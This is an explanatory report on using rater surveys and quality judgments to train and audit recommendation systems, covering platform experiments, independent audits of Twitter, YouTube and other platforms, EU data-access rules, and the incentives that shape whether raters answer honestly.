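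People who answer surveys may differ from people who ignore them. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that a user will answer a survey when shown one, and weight each answer by $1/p$. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding counts 50 times, and one from someone with a 50% chance counts twice. This is sensible if everyone is honest, but a fake account that looked like a reluctant respondent would gain extra influence. The advantage might not last, because the number of surveys a user has already answered is one of the most important inputs to the estimate.

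### How a few answers steer the whole system

The shortage of answers is extreme. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, as Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a response. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Ordinary training would drown the answers in records of behaviour, so Li and colleagues gave them a small set of parameters of their own and trained the system on a weighted sum of three errors:

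$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{survey}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

The behaviour term measures how badly the main ranking fits what people watched, liked and skipped. The survey term does the same for a separate set of scores, which should put videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't. For one such pair, with scores $\hat{s}^+$ and $\hat{s}^-$, the error is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{s}^+ - \hat{s}^-)}}.$$

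The error is about 0.13 if the satisfying video scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. The alignment term then pushes the main ranking in the same direction. Only the main ranking decides what people see, so the survey has to influence it during training.

Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. In one part, the rate of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and watch time by 0.6%, and in the other, both rose by 0.5%. The gains were small, but the questionnaire evidently did not drive people away.

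### Effects on quality and on use of the platform

A week may be too short to measure how quality terms affect use. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss, reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months watch time was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it removed some quality terms from a random group of users' feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that judged quality terms by a two-week test could easily reject ones that would eventually make up for the early loss in use.

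Those experiments tested quality measures in general, and there is less evidence about surveys in particular. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking kept people on a platform. Meta has since reported that its Reels model improved retention, without saying by how much, and raised total engagement by 5.2% in a test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, but Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same survey, so these two changes are weak evidence of better quality in any wider sense. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by only 0.34%.

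In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicting whether users would say a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the question didn't mention misinformation. This is the most encouraging result for surveys of ordinary users, but the test was too short to show whether publishers would have found ways around the change.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that independent researchers ran on Facebook, Reddit and X. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Each person received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives reordered posts using automated ratings of qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another inserted stories from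 95 news sources that experts considered credible.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the platforms lost little or no active use. Users reported slightly fewer positive experiences with their feeds, and their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

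Language models or experts supplied the ratings in this experiment, not a crowd, so it cannot show how a feed trained on crowd judgments would perform. But it suggests that a ranking system can give weight to something other than engagement for months without losing many users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened any effect on people who mostly used their phones.

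### Tournesol as a working recommender

On Tournesol, a rater picks any two videos and moves a slider towards the one that "should be more largely recommended". Hoang and colleagues store each answer as a whole number from −10 to 10, where negative numbers favour the first video, zero is a tie and numbers further from zero indicate a stronger preference. If a rater compares the same pair again, the new answer replaces the old one. Raters can also compare the videos on other criteria. VentureBeat's list includes "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "important and actionable". Tournesol calculates the scores for each criterion separately.

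Tournesol hides other people's votes from raters while they compare videos, to limit herding. VentureBeat cites research showing that a single extra upvote on a comment can lead to more and more upvotes.

By August 2023 about 7,000 people had made 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos on Tournesol, and more than 2,000 new comparisons were arriving each week. The average was roughly 20 comparisons per rater and, since each comparison involves two videos, 10 per video. The videos form about 364 million possible pairs, so raters had judged fewer than one pair in 2,500. Tournesol uses the existing comparisons to infer how videos that haven't been compared directly would rank. If people prefer video A to B and B to C, then A probably deserves a higher score than C.

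The scores feed directly into recommendations on Tournesol's website. A browser extension for Firefox and Chrome also shows these recommendations on YouTube's home page, even to people without a Tournesol account, and lets raters compare videos they have just watched. The project therefore needs no permission from YouTube, but it reaches only people who seek it out. In August 2023 it had over 7,000 users across the website and the extensions. In May 2026, Mozilla's add-on store listed 1,707 users of the Firefox extension, which the developers had updated that month.

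Lê Nguyên Hoang told VentureBeat that the lack of data was by far the main limitation. Ten comparisons may be enough to tell an excellent video from a terrible one, but a small group of fans could change a typical video's score by adding ten more.

Tournesol publishes its dataset, so other researchers can train models on it or check its scores. Raters can keep their judgment of a video private, for instance if it criticises their employer or government, and Tournesol then leaves any comparison involving that video out of the public data. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this protects raters but makes the system somewhat less secure, because outsiders cannot inspect private comparisons for signs of manipulation.

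### How a false judgment spreads

On a site that ranks only by direct ratings, a false rating mostly harms the video it concerns. A prediction model can spread the error much further. *ROLeR* (2024) describes a recommendation method that fills in a person's missing feedback by averaging the feedback of the most similar people. Engineers can also fill in a video's missing ratings by averaging those of similar videos, but then a false rating of one video can distort the estimates for others.

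Suppose a model predicts the quality of an unrated video by averaging the ratings of the five most similar rated videos. If each of those five has one rating, a 4, the prediction is 4. If an attacker then gets one of those ratings changed to 1, the prediction falls to (16 + 1)/5 = 3.4. If the attacked video is among the five nearest neighbours of 2,000 unrated videos, the predictions for all 2,000 fall by 0.6 points. An attacker who understood the model would therefore target videos that resemble many others. Using the median instead of the average would keep the prediction at 4 after one false rating, but three false ratings of 1 would lower it to 1.

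Large platforms use neural networks, which can spread errors in much the same way even though they have no explicit list of neighbours. TikTok's survey model represents each user, video and author as an embedding, a list of learned numbers. False complaints about a few of an author's videos can change that author's embedding, and so affect predictions for videos the author has not made yet. Meta also uses its survey model's predictions as training labels for some of the models that choose candidates for the feed, so an error in those predictions could prevent a video from being considered at all.

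Such errors may be slow to correct because a demoted video gets fewer views. On a platform that surveys viewers at random, fewer views mean fewer honest answers to outweigh the false ones. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with 3,000 views has less than a one-in-three chance of receiving any answers.

Random surveys make it hard to submit false answers in bulk. If a questionnaire appears on one view in 200, an attacker would need around 200,000 views to submit 1,000 answers. Buttons that are always available, such as "report" and "see less like this", lack this protection. People often use them strategically to influence what others see, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and some platforms respond by capping how much these signals can count. Other platforms have explored giving each user a trust score to decide whether a report should demote a post immediately or go to a human reviewer.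 Tournesol lets raters choose what they rate, so it limits each rater's voting right and uses scoring methods that resist extreme judgments.

### How creators adapt to the measure

Creators can improve their scores without submitting any false judgments. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people start aiming for it. This has already happened to engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages aimed at groups such as Christians and African Americans, mainly by reposting material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

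Quality surveys give creators something new to optimize for. Eight days after Meta announced its Reels model, Lakhani (2026) explained its implications to affiliate marketers, who earn commission on the sales they generate, in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*. This shows only that marketers were paying attention, because learning to exploit a model takes longer than eight days.

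The way a survey is run can give creators ways to raise their scores without improving their videos. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only to people who have watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Suppose 100 people start a video and 60 of them would be satisfied with it. If everyone stays and answers, the satisfaction rate is 60%. If the creator makes the opening so specific that 30 of the other 40 leave before the questionnaire can appear, the rate rises to 60/70, or 86%. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, because a clear opening is useful to viewers and the people who left wasted less of their time. Begging viewers for five stars would be harder to defend.

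Creators' adaptation to a ranking system can be good if the easiest way to score well is to make better content. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them, partly because creators would have reason to produce different content. Their experiment could not test this because it changed the feeds of fewer than 7,000 people, too few to affect what creators across three platforms found worth making.

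Platforms can make gaming harder by using several measures that are difficult to satisfy together. Even if viewers love a flat-Earth video, on YouTube it also has to score well on a model trained on evaluators' judgments. Platforms can also change the question they ask raters, but this lets them manipulate the results themselves. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

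Another response to manipulation is to keep details of the ranking system secret. Facebook did not disclose how much reach an untrusted publisher lost, which made its system harder to exploit but left publishers and researchers unable to check whether the penalty was fair. Tournesol, by contrast, publishes its code and much of its data, so anyone planning to manipulate its scores can study how it calculates them.

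## Auditing a ranking system with quality judgments

An outsider can measure the quality of a platform's recommendations without seeing its code. The auditor collects items from people's feeds, asks raters to judge them, and compares the ratings with ratings of items from another feed. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the items and raters, since the arithmetic is simple.

### From a claim to a set of ratings

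An audit needs a claim that the data could contradict, and "the algorithm promotes rubbish" is too vague for that. A testable version would be that raters call the first ten videos on French users' home pages low quality more often than the ten newest videos from channels those users subscribe to. Many auditors also register their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

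But registration doesn't protect against faulty data. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) audited AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars. In a preliminary analysis, being listed with a third-party data provider appeared to improve a venue's chances of being recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70. But the software had matched some venues' names wrongly. After the auditors corrected the matches, the ratio fell to 0.84, which was not significantly different from no effect.

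The sample should represent what people see, which can differ greatly from what the platform hosts. An auditor can collect real users' feeds, run bots that imitate users, or sample posts in proportion to their views. If bad items are rare, the auditor can oversample suspicious ones and correct for this later. *Dear Algo* (2026) oversampled this way to check a language model that labels recommendations as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. The model had labelled 2,212 records irrelevant and 32,526 relevant, and the auditors drew 90 of each, so in an overall estimate each sampled irrelevant record stands for about 25 records and each relevant one for about 361.

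The comparison feed determines what the audit can show. If 12% of someone's recommendations are bad, the algorithm may be at fault, or the person may follow bad accounts. Comparing them with a chronological feed from the same accounts helps separate these causes. Comparing them with a feed from last year's algorithm would instead show whether the system had improved.

Raters shouldn't know which feed an item came from, because they might judge it by the feed's reputation. For *PaperFlow* (2026), three people scored 36 lists of recommended research papers without seeing which of six methods had produced each list. An auditor comparing individual items from two feeds can mix the items together and show them in random order.

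Having several people rate each item also helps. In the *Dear Algo* audit, all three raters agreed on only 118 of 300 items. Honest mistakes usually make two feeds look more alike than they are. Suppose 12% of one feed and 8% of another are truly bad, and raters recognise 80% of bad items but also mark 10% of good ones as bad. They will call 18.4% of the first feed and 15.6% of the second bad, so a gap of 4 percentage points shrinks to 2.8.

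### The size of the gap and its uncertainty

Suppose raters judge 400 items from an algorithm's feed and 400 from a chronological feed, with one rating per item. They call 48 of the first set (12%) and 32 of the second (8%) low quality, a gap of 4 points. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −0.1 to 8.1 points. It just includes zero, so the auditor can't rule out that the feeds are equally good. Even if 12% and 8% are the true rates, an audit of this size would find a significant gap only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 880 items per feed.

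This calculation treats the items as independent, but items from one person's feed tend to resemble each other. If the 400 items in each feed came from 40 people, with ten items per person, and items from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The margin of error would grow from 4.1 to 5.7 points. Auditors can recover some of the lost precision by taking both feeds from the same people, so that differences between people largely cancel.

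A larger sample does not protect the audit against hostile raters. If 5% of the chronological feed's ratings come from people who always answer "low quality", its measured low-quality rate rises from 8% to 0.95 × 8% + 5% = 12.6%, so twenty false ratings are enough to erase the gap.

| Hostile ratings | Algorithm's feed | Chronological feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 points |
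| 5% of the chronological feed's | 12.0% | 12.6% | −0.6 points |
| 5% of the algorithm's | 16.4% | 8.0% | 8.4 points |
| 5% of both | 16.4% | 12.6% | 3.8 points |

The platform and the creators its algorithm favours would gain from an attack on the chronological feed. The platform's critics would gain from an attack on the algorithm's feed, which would more than double the gap between the two feeds. If raters can't tell the feeds apart, a hostile rater has to condemn items from both, and 95% of the gap remains. Hiding the source of each item therefore protects the audit from manipulation as well as prejudice, unless raters can recognise where the items came from.

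### Why volunteer databases give poor base rates

An auditor can't use Tournesol's public data to work out what share of YouTube's recommendations are bad, because Tournesol's volunteer raters choose which videos to compare. Suppose YouTube recommends 1,000 videos, of which 100 are bad, and the volunteers rate 20% of the good ones but only 2% of the bad ones. The database then contains 180 good videos and 2 bad ones. An auditor using it would estimate that about 1% of the recommendations were bad, when the true figure is 10%.

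Tournesol's designers ran into this problem when calculating scores. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solidago* that most videos people rate on the platform are of high quality. Tournesol's method centres the rated videos' scores roughly on zero, which is also the default score of an unrated video, so an average rated video would have tied with a random YouTube video.

To correct this, the designers estimate the 15th-percentile score among rated videos and subtract it from every rated video's score. If that score is −0.8, an average rated video moves from 0 to 0.8. An unrated video stays at 0, which now places it near the 15th percentile of rated videos.

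This correction is sensible for a recommender, which would otherwise treat an unknown video as equal to one that volunteers had thought worth rating. But the 15% is the designers' assumption, so an auditor can't use it as evidence of how good YouTube's videos are or what share of its recommendations are bad. Testing the assumption would require drawing random YouTube videos and asking Tournesol's raters to compare them with videos already in the database.

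Letting raters choose what to rate can also distort the scores. Hoang and colleagues simulated raters who preferred to rate videos they liked, and found that this preference made the final scores less accurate. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing a sample before asking people to rate it, which also makes it harder for attackers to choose their targets.

### Why training data can't double as an audit

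Reusing the training judgments for an audit would save money, but it would make almost any system look good. Suppose 1,000 videos all deserve a score of 3.5, and honest mistakes give their average ratings a standard deviation of 0.5. A system that recommends the top 10% will pick the videos that were overrated the most. Those videos average about 4.4 in the training data, but new raters would give them about 3.5. An audit with the old ratings would therefore show an improvement of 0.9 points when there was none.

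False ratings also make a ranking system look better than it is. If a campaign inflates the scores of ten bad videos and the system recommends them as a result, the same scores will improve the system's audit results.

Engineers commonly guard against the first problem by testing a model on data they didn't use to fit it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) tests the model behind Community Notes this way, fitting it to one week's ratings and measuring its error on both those ratings and the following week's. A much larger error on the second set would suggest that the model had partly learned chance patterns in the first week's ratings.

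Auditing a model on a random held-out part of the same data gives little protection against a manipulation campaign. If 5% of the ratings are hostile, about 5% of the held-out ratings will be hostile too, and a model that has learned the attackers' preferences will score higher for it. For an independent audit, the auditor needs to recruit raters separately, ideally through a different channel.

The held-out sample should also be secret. Engineers who know which items the auditor will use can fix the ranking of those items only, and attackers who know can concentrate their false ratings on them. The sample becomes less secret with each published score, because engineers can learn something from it about what the auditor wants. Replacing the items regularly slows this down. The auditor can publish the sampling method at the start and the items after they are retired, so that outsiders can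 still check the work.

Creators can learn what raters like without knowing which videos the auditor will test, so keeping the sample secret doesn't stop them from adapting to the quality measure.

### The survey audit of Twitter

The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues is a good model of how to compare two feeds. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited up to 150 people a day from a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected each person's engagement-ranked tweets behind an overlay that hid them, and the researchers obtained the chronological tweets directly from Twitter. Participants then judged the tweets from both feeds mixed together, and if a tweet appeared in both, they saw it only once.

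Milli and colleagues tested for statistical significance by repeatedly swapping the labels on participants' two feeds at random and checking how often the shuffled data gave a gap as large as the real one. Each person serves as their own comparison, so it matters little if some are stricter than others. They tested 26 outcomes, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant even if the algorithm had no effect. All their significant results remained significant after a much stricter correction for this.

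Participants judged that the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the opposing political side. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The algorithm made participants happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring users back. When the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the tweets' content, its answers showed a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the participants' own politics produced the result.

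The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, because it affects whom people choose to follow. The study may therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

Paid participants had little to gain from a false answer, but critics or defenders of Twitter could have signed up. Even with the tweets mixed together, they could have partly worked out which ones the algorithm had chosen, since a tweet from an account they didn't follow had probably come from the algorithm. About 40 such people would have made up 5% of the sample.

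### Mozilla's audits of YouTube

For the Mozilla Foundation's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. The foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, deliberately left "regret" undefined. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching, so the rate was about 45% higher for recommended videos.

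Search results are a weak comparison for recommendations, because people who search have already said what they want and because an algorithm also ranks the results. Mozilla also emphasised that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. That share means little by itself, because recommendations account for 70% of all watch time on YouTube, according to Mozilla's report.

Mozilla's research assistants judged that only 12.2% of the reported videos should have been kept off YouTube or out of its recommendations. Applying that share to the regret rate for recommended videos gives about 1.7 unfit videos in every 10,000. YouTube estimated that videos breaking its rules received about 17 of every 10,000 views. Mozilla took some reassurance that its regret rate was no higher than YouTube's figure, although the two measure different things. The far smaller number of unfit videos suggests that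 volunteers did not report most of the bad videos they saw.

According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* website, only 1,662 people filed the 3,362 reports. A hundred people filing ten false reports each would have added about 30% to the total. Someone campaigning to embarrass YouTube could easily have done this, because volunteers knew whether they had searched for a video, and a creator could have reported a rival. The reports are useful for finding examples of bad recommendations, but much less useful for estimating how common such recommendations are.

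Mozilla's second study, *Does this button work?*, was harder to corrupt because it was a randomised experiment. It tested whether YouTube's controls let people stop unwanted recommendations, using data from 22,722 participants and about 568 million recommended videos. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the participant's group, but did nothing in a control group (Popular Science, *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*).

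Research assistants then judged whether the videos in about 40,000 pairs were similar. Each pair contained a rejected video and a later recommendation. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* defines the bad-recommendation rate as the share of pairs judged similar. According to Tubefilter (2022), the rate was 39% in the control group and 28% among people whose button removed the video from their watch history.

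| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The research assistants assessed pairs that Mozilla considered high-risk, so the 39% rate doesn't estimate the share of bad videos in an ordinary feed. The comparison between groups is more reliable. Volunteers for a Mozilla project may well dislike YouTube, but random assignment spreads that dislike evenly across the groups, and the participants didn't judge the outcome. The research assistants were best placed to bias the result, and YouTube had the most to gain from a flattering one. Mozilla also acknowledged that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, especially if the person keeps watching videos about it.

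### Fact-checkers' audit of six platforms

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) measures how much false or misleading content people see on six platforms. It covers posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. A group of European fact-checkers and researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and collected some 3.3 million posts.

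It then sampled 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. One fact-checker in each country labelled all the posts, and another independently labelled 100 per platform. The intervals account for both sample size and disagreement between the fact-checkers.

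Misleading posts made up 25.0% of the total on TikTok (95% interval 22.6% to 27.5%), 14.9% on Facebook, 10.6% on X and 1.0% on LinkedIn. The total also included credible posts and unverifiable ones, such as opinions, but excluded entertainment and other irrelevant material, so TikTok's figure doesn't mean that a quarter of all its videos are misleading. Half the keywords were neutral and half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, and a different mix could have given a different rate.

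The audit also has no comparison feed, so it shows what people viewed but not whether the ranking system, their own choices or the supply of posts was responsible.

Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) put TikTok at about 20% in the spring of 2025. The rise to 25% may be partly due to a change in method, because TikTok gave the group access to its data service only in time for the second measurement. Repeating an audit is still worthwhile, because a platform can more easily behave well for one inspection than for a series. A study for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also recommends regular evaluations, according to the OECD's *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content*.

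Fact-checking organisations have a professional interest in showing that misinformation is common, so a sceptic might want raters from outside the field to repeat some of the labelling. Someone could also distort the audit without rating anything, by buying fake views for a misleading post. The post would then be more likely to enter the sample and make the platform look worse. Platforms could gain by withholding data.

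### Access to platform data

Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, first in December 2024 and again in October 2025, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube let the group query their data services. For the other three, it used search functions and tools made by other companies.

The requests relied on the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider this route first in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If public data isn't enough, Article 40(4) lets them apply to a national regulator for vetted researcher status.

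The second route opened on 29 October 2025. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that it covers data about recommendations and algorithms. Applicants must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to the Polish regulator UKE's notice *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025). These requirements should keep out auditors who work for a platform or its competitors.

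The law limits what researchers can use platform data to study, as well as who can request it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that vetted researchers may request data to investigate systemic risks in the EU. Research on disinformation qualifies, but an audit of whether YouTube recommends enough good mathematics videos might not, even though Tournesol's raters would consider that a reasonable question.

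*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers remained. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), a set of notes on a September conference talk by Bruns, describes Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

The Act also requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year and undergo an outside audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the resulting documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. The auditors assess a company's safeguards, which is different from asking raters to judge the quality of its feed. The platform pays for the audit, so the auditor has a commercial reason to avoid upsetting it.

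Outside the EU, auditors have fewer rights and have lost some of their tools. Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, the year of the audit by Milli and colleagues, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Auditors can still use browser extensions like Mozilla's, which let users donate their own feeds, but the data then comes only from people who volunteer.

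## Why raters answer honestly, carelessly or strategically

Both training and auditing depend on raters who examine an item properly and report what they think of it. Raters can fail by making too little effort, by conforming (giving the answer they expect from other people) or by misreporting to change an item's score. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, paying raters when they agree with each other might persuade more people to take part, but it also gives them a reason to conform.

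### Effort and conformity

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that forming an opinion takes time, while the benefits of sharing it go to other people. At the time, the news site Slashdot gave users "karma" points for rating comments. Its staff noticed that some ratings arrived faster than anyone could have read the comments, so these users were evidently rating for the points without reading.

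Unpaid raters can skip hard items. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared Community Notes on posts that were easy and hard to fact-check. People wrote about as many notes on the hard posts, but each extra point on a difficulty scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings per note. "Helpful" ratings fell by about 5, while the fall in "not helpful" ratings was not statistically significant, so raters had apparently stayed away rather than disagreed with the notes. Some of them may have been right to abstain, since a guess would only have added noise, but if everyone abstains on hard questions, the system will mostly produce answers to easy ones.

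Even careful raters may conform when they are rewarded for agreeing with others. Miller and colleagues imagine an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with that customer would discourage an honest complaint. The site would then lose complaints about sellers with excellent records, which are the most informative ones.

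### Do ordinary raters game a ranking system?

*Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested for deliberate misreporting. Of 1,130 Americans recruited through Lucid, 984 completed the survey. Each participant saw ten mainstream, ten hyperpartisan and ten fake news sites, drawn at random from a list of 89. Participants said whether they recognised each site and how much they trusted it, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely". Half of them first read that the overall results would go to Facebook, with the aim of showing content from highly trusted sites to more people and content from distrusted sites to fewer. This gave them a reason to exaggerate that the other participants lacked.

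Across both groups, people rated mainstream sites 0.74 points higher than the rest. Being told about Facebook narrowed this gap by 0.02 points, which was not significant (p = 0.655). The standard error implies a 95% interval from a narrowing of 0.13 points to a widening of 0.08, so being told probably did not make participants much worse at telling good sites from bad. On the 60 sites that professional fact-checkers had rated, participants' ratings tracked the fact-checkers' about equally well in both groups.

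| Correlation with fact-checkers | Not told | Told about Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties, weighted equally | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| Democrats | 0.884 | 0.887 |
| Republicans | 0.726 | 0.686 |

None of these differences between the two groups was significant. But the parties' ratings of individual sites were slightly further apart among people who knew about Facebook (p = 0.035). Strategic rating would produce this pattern, but Epstein and colleagues had not planned this test in advance, so the evidence is weaker than for their main result.

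They explain that the shifts cancelled out in the average because they were roughly symmetric. For example, if Republicans raise a conservative site by 0.2 points and Democrats lower it by 0.2, its score stays the same when the parties are weighted equally. In a crowd that was 80% Democrats, a simple average would fall by 0.12. Symmetric shifts can still bias an equally weighted score. If each party raised its own side's sites by 0.2 and left the others alone, every partisan site would gain 0.1 points over neutral ones.

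Participants in the experiment also had little influence on the results. Each site received about 330 ratings, so changing one answer from 1 to 5 would have moved its average by about 0.012 points. A rater has far more influence on a Tournesol video with ten comparisons. Participants in the experiment may also have doubted that Facebook would use an academic survey. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might inflate their ratings more if the platform itself were asking.

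The experiment also included no organised group. Epstein and colleagues argue that most Americans don't care enough about politics to lie in a survey, which is plausible for people recruited at random. The owner of a fake news site has much more to gain from lying. The result is therefore good evidence that a platform can tell invited raters how their answers will be used without ruining the answers, but it offers little evidence about a site where anyone can volunteer.

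### Paying for agreement

Suppose a rater watches a video and thinks it is bad, but expects 60% of other raters to call it good. If the platform pays $1 for matching another rater's answer, saying "bad" earns 40 cents on average and saying "good" earns 60. The rater earns more by lying, even if they don't care how the video ranks.

Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, pays raters for how well their reports predict other people's reports. The rater still says only "good" or "bad". Using past ratings, the platform calculates how likely another rater is to call the video good, given that report. It then compares this forecast with the answer of one other person, the reference rater, and pays according to a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probabilities they believe.

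One proper rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Say that past ratings show that when one rater calls a video bad, another calls it good 60% of the time, and when one calls it good, another agrees 80% of the time. If the platform adds $2 to the logarithm to keep every payment positive, raters earn these amounts:

| Rater's report | Reference rater says "good" | Reference rater says "bad" |
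|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.78 | $0.39 |
| Bad | $1.49 | $1.08 |

The rater who thought the video was bad now expects 0.6 × $1.49 + 0.4 × $1.08 = $1.33 for saying so and 0.6 × $1.78 + 0.4 × $0.39 = $1.22 for lying. Saying "good" pays $0.29 more if the reference rater agrees, but $0.69 less if they don't. A rater who thought the video was good also does better by being honest, expecting $1.50 rather than $1.41.

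The payments in the table do much less to encourage effort. In this example three quarters of honest reports are "good", so someone who never watches the video and always says "good" earns $1.43 on average, compared with $1.46 for an honest rater who watches it. Miller and colleagues show that a platform can multiply all the payments to make effort worthwhile without weakening the incentive to be honest. If watching takes time the rater values at 50 cents, the payments here must be about 19 times as large. Even if the platform then subtracts a constant so that the smallest payment is zero, it would pay about $20 per rating.

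A cheaper payment table pays $3.33 when both raters say "good", $10 when both say "bad" and nothing when they disagree. It just covers the 50 cents of effort but still costs $3 per rating, which is six times the value of the time and far more than the about 9 cents per rating in the study by Allen and colleagues.

Larger payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest if the conflict is small. Miller and colleagues' method could make honesty worthwhile for a restaurant owner's cousin who would slightly prefer to post a flattering review. It would be far too expensive to do the same for a creator who stands to make thousands of dollars from a higher ranking.

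### Why everyone might still say "good"

Under peer prediction, honesty pays best only for raters who expect other raters to be honest. If everyone else always says "good", the first table pays a rater $1.78 for also saying "good" and $1.49 for saying "bad". This is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Honest reporting is another equilibrium, but it pays only $1.46 on average. Under the cheaper table, raters are tempted to agree on "bad", which pays everyone $10 instead of $3.

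Miller and colleagues suggest choosing reference raters at random after all the ratings are in, which makes collusion harder to arrange. The platform can also fund each rater's payment from another rater's account, so that the group as a whole can't profit. Outside experts could investigate suspicious patterns. These measures are reasonable against raters who collude for money, but much less so against a campaign willing to lose money to promote a video.

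*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled experiment on whether people find these equilibria. Almost 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers took the role of children who had each received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house. A clown asked them which kind they had received and paid them by comparing their answers. In one version, three players repeated the game for 20 rounds. Honest answers earned $0.91 on average, but each player earned $1.50 if all three always claimed to have M&M's.

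Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of past answers. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Gao and colleagues then tried two payment tables, for groups of four, designed to discourage unanimous answers. Few groups settled on one answer, but none settled on honesty. Among people who were instead paid $0.90 whatever they said, two thirds were honest in every round.

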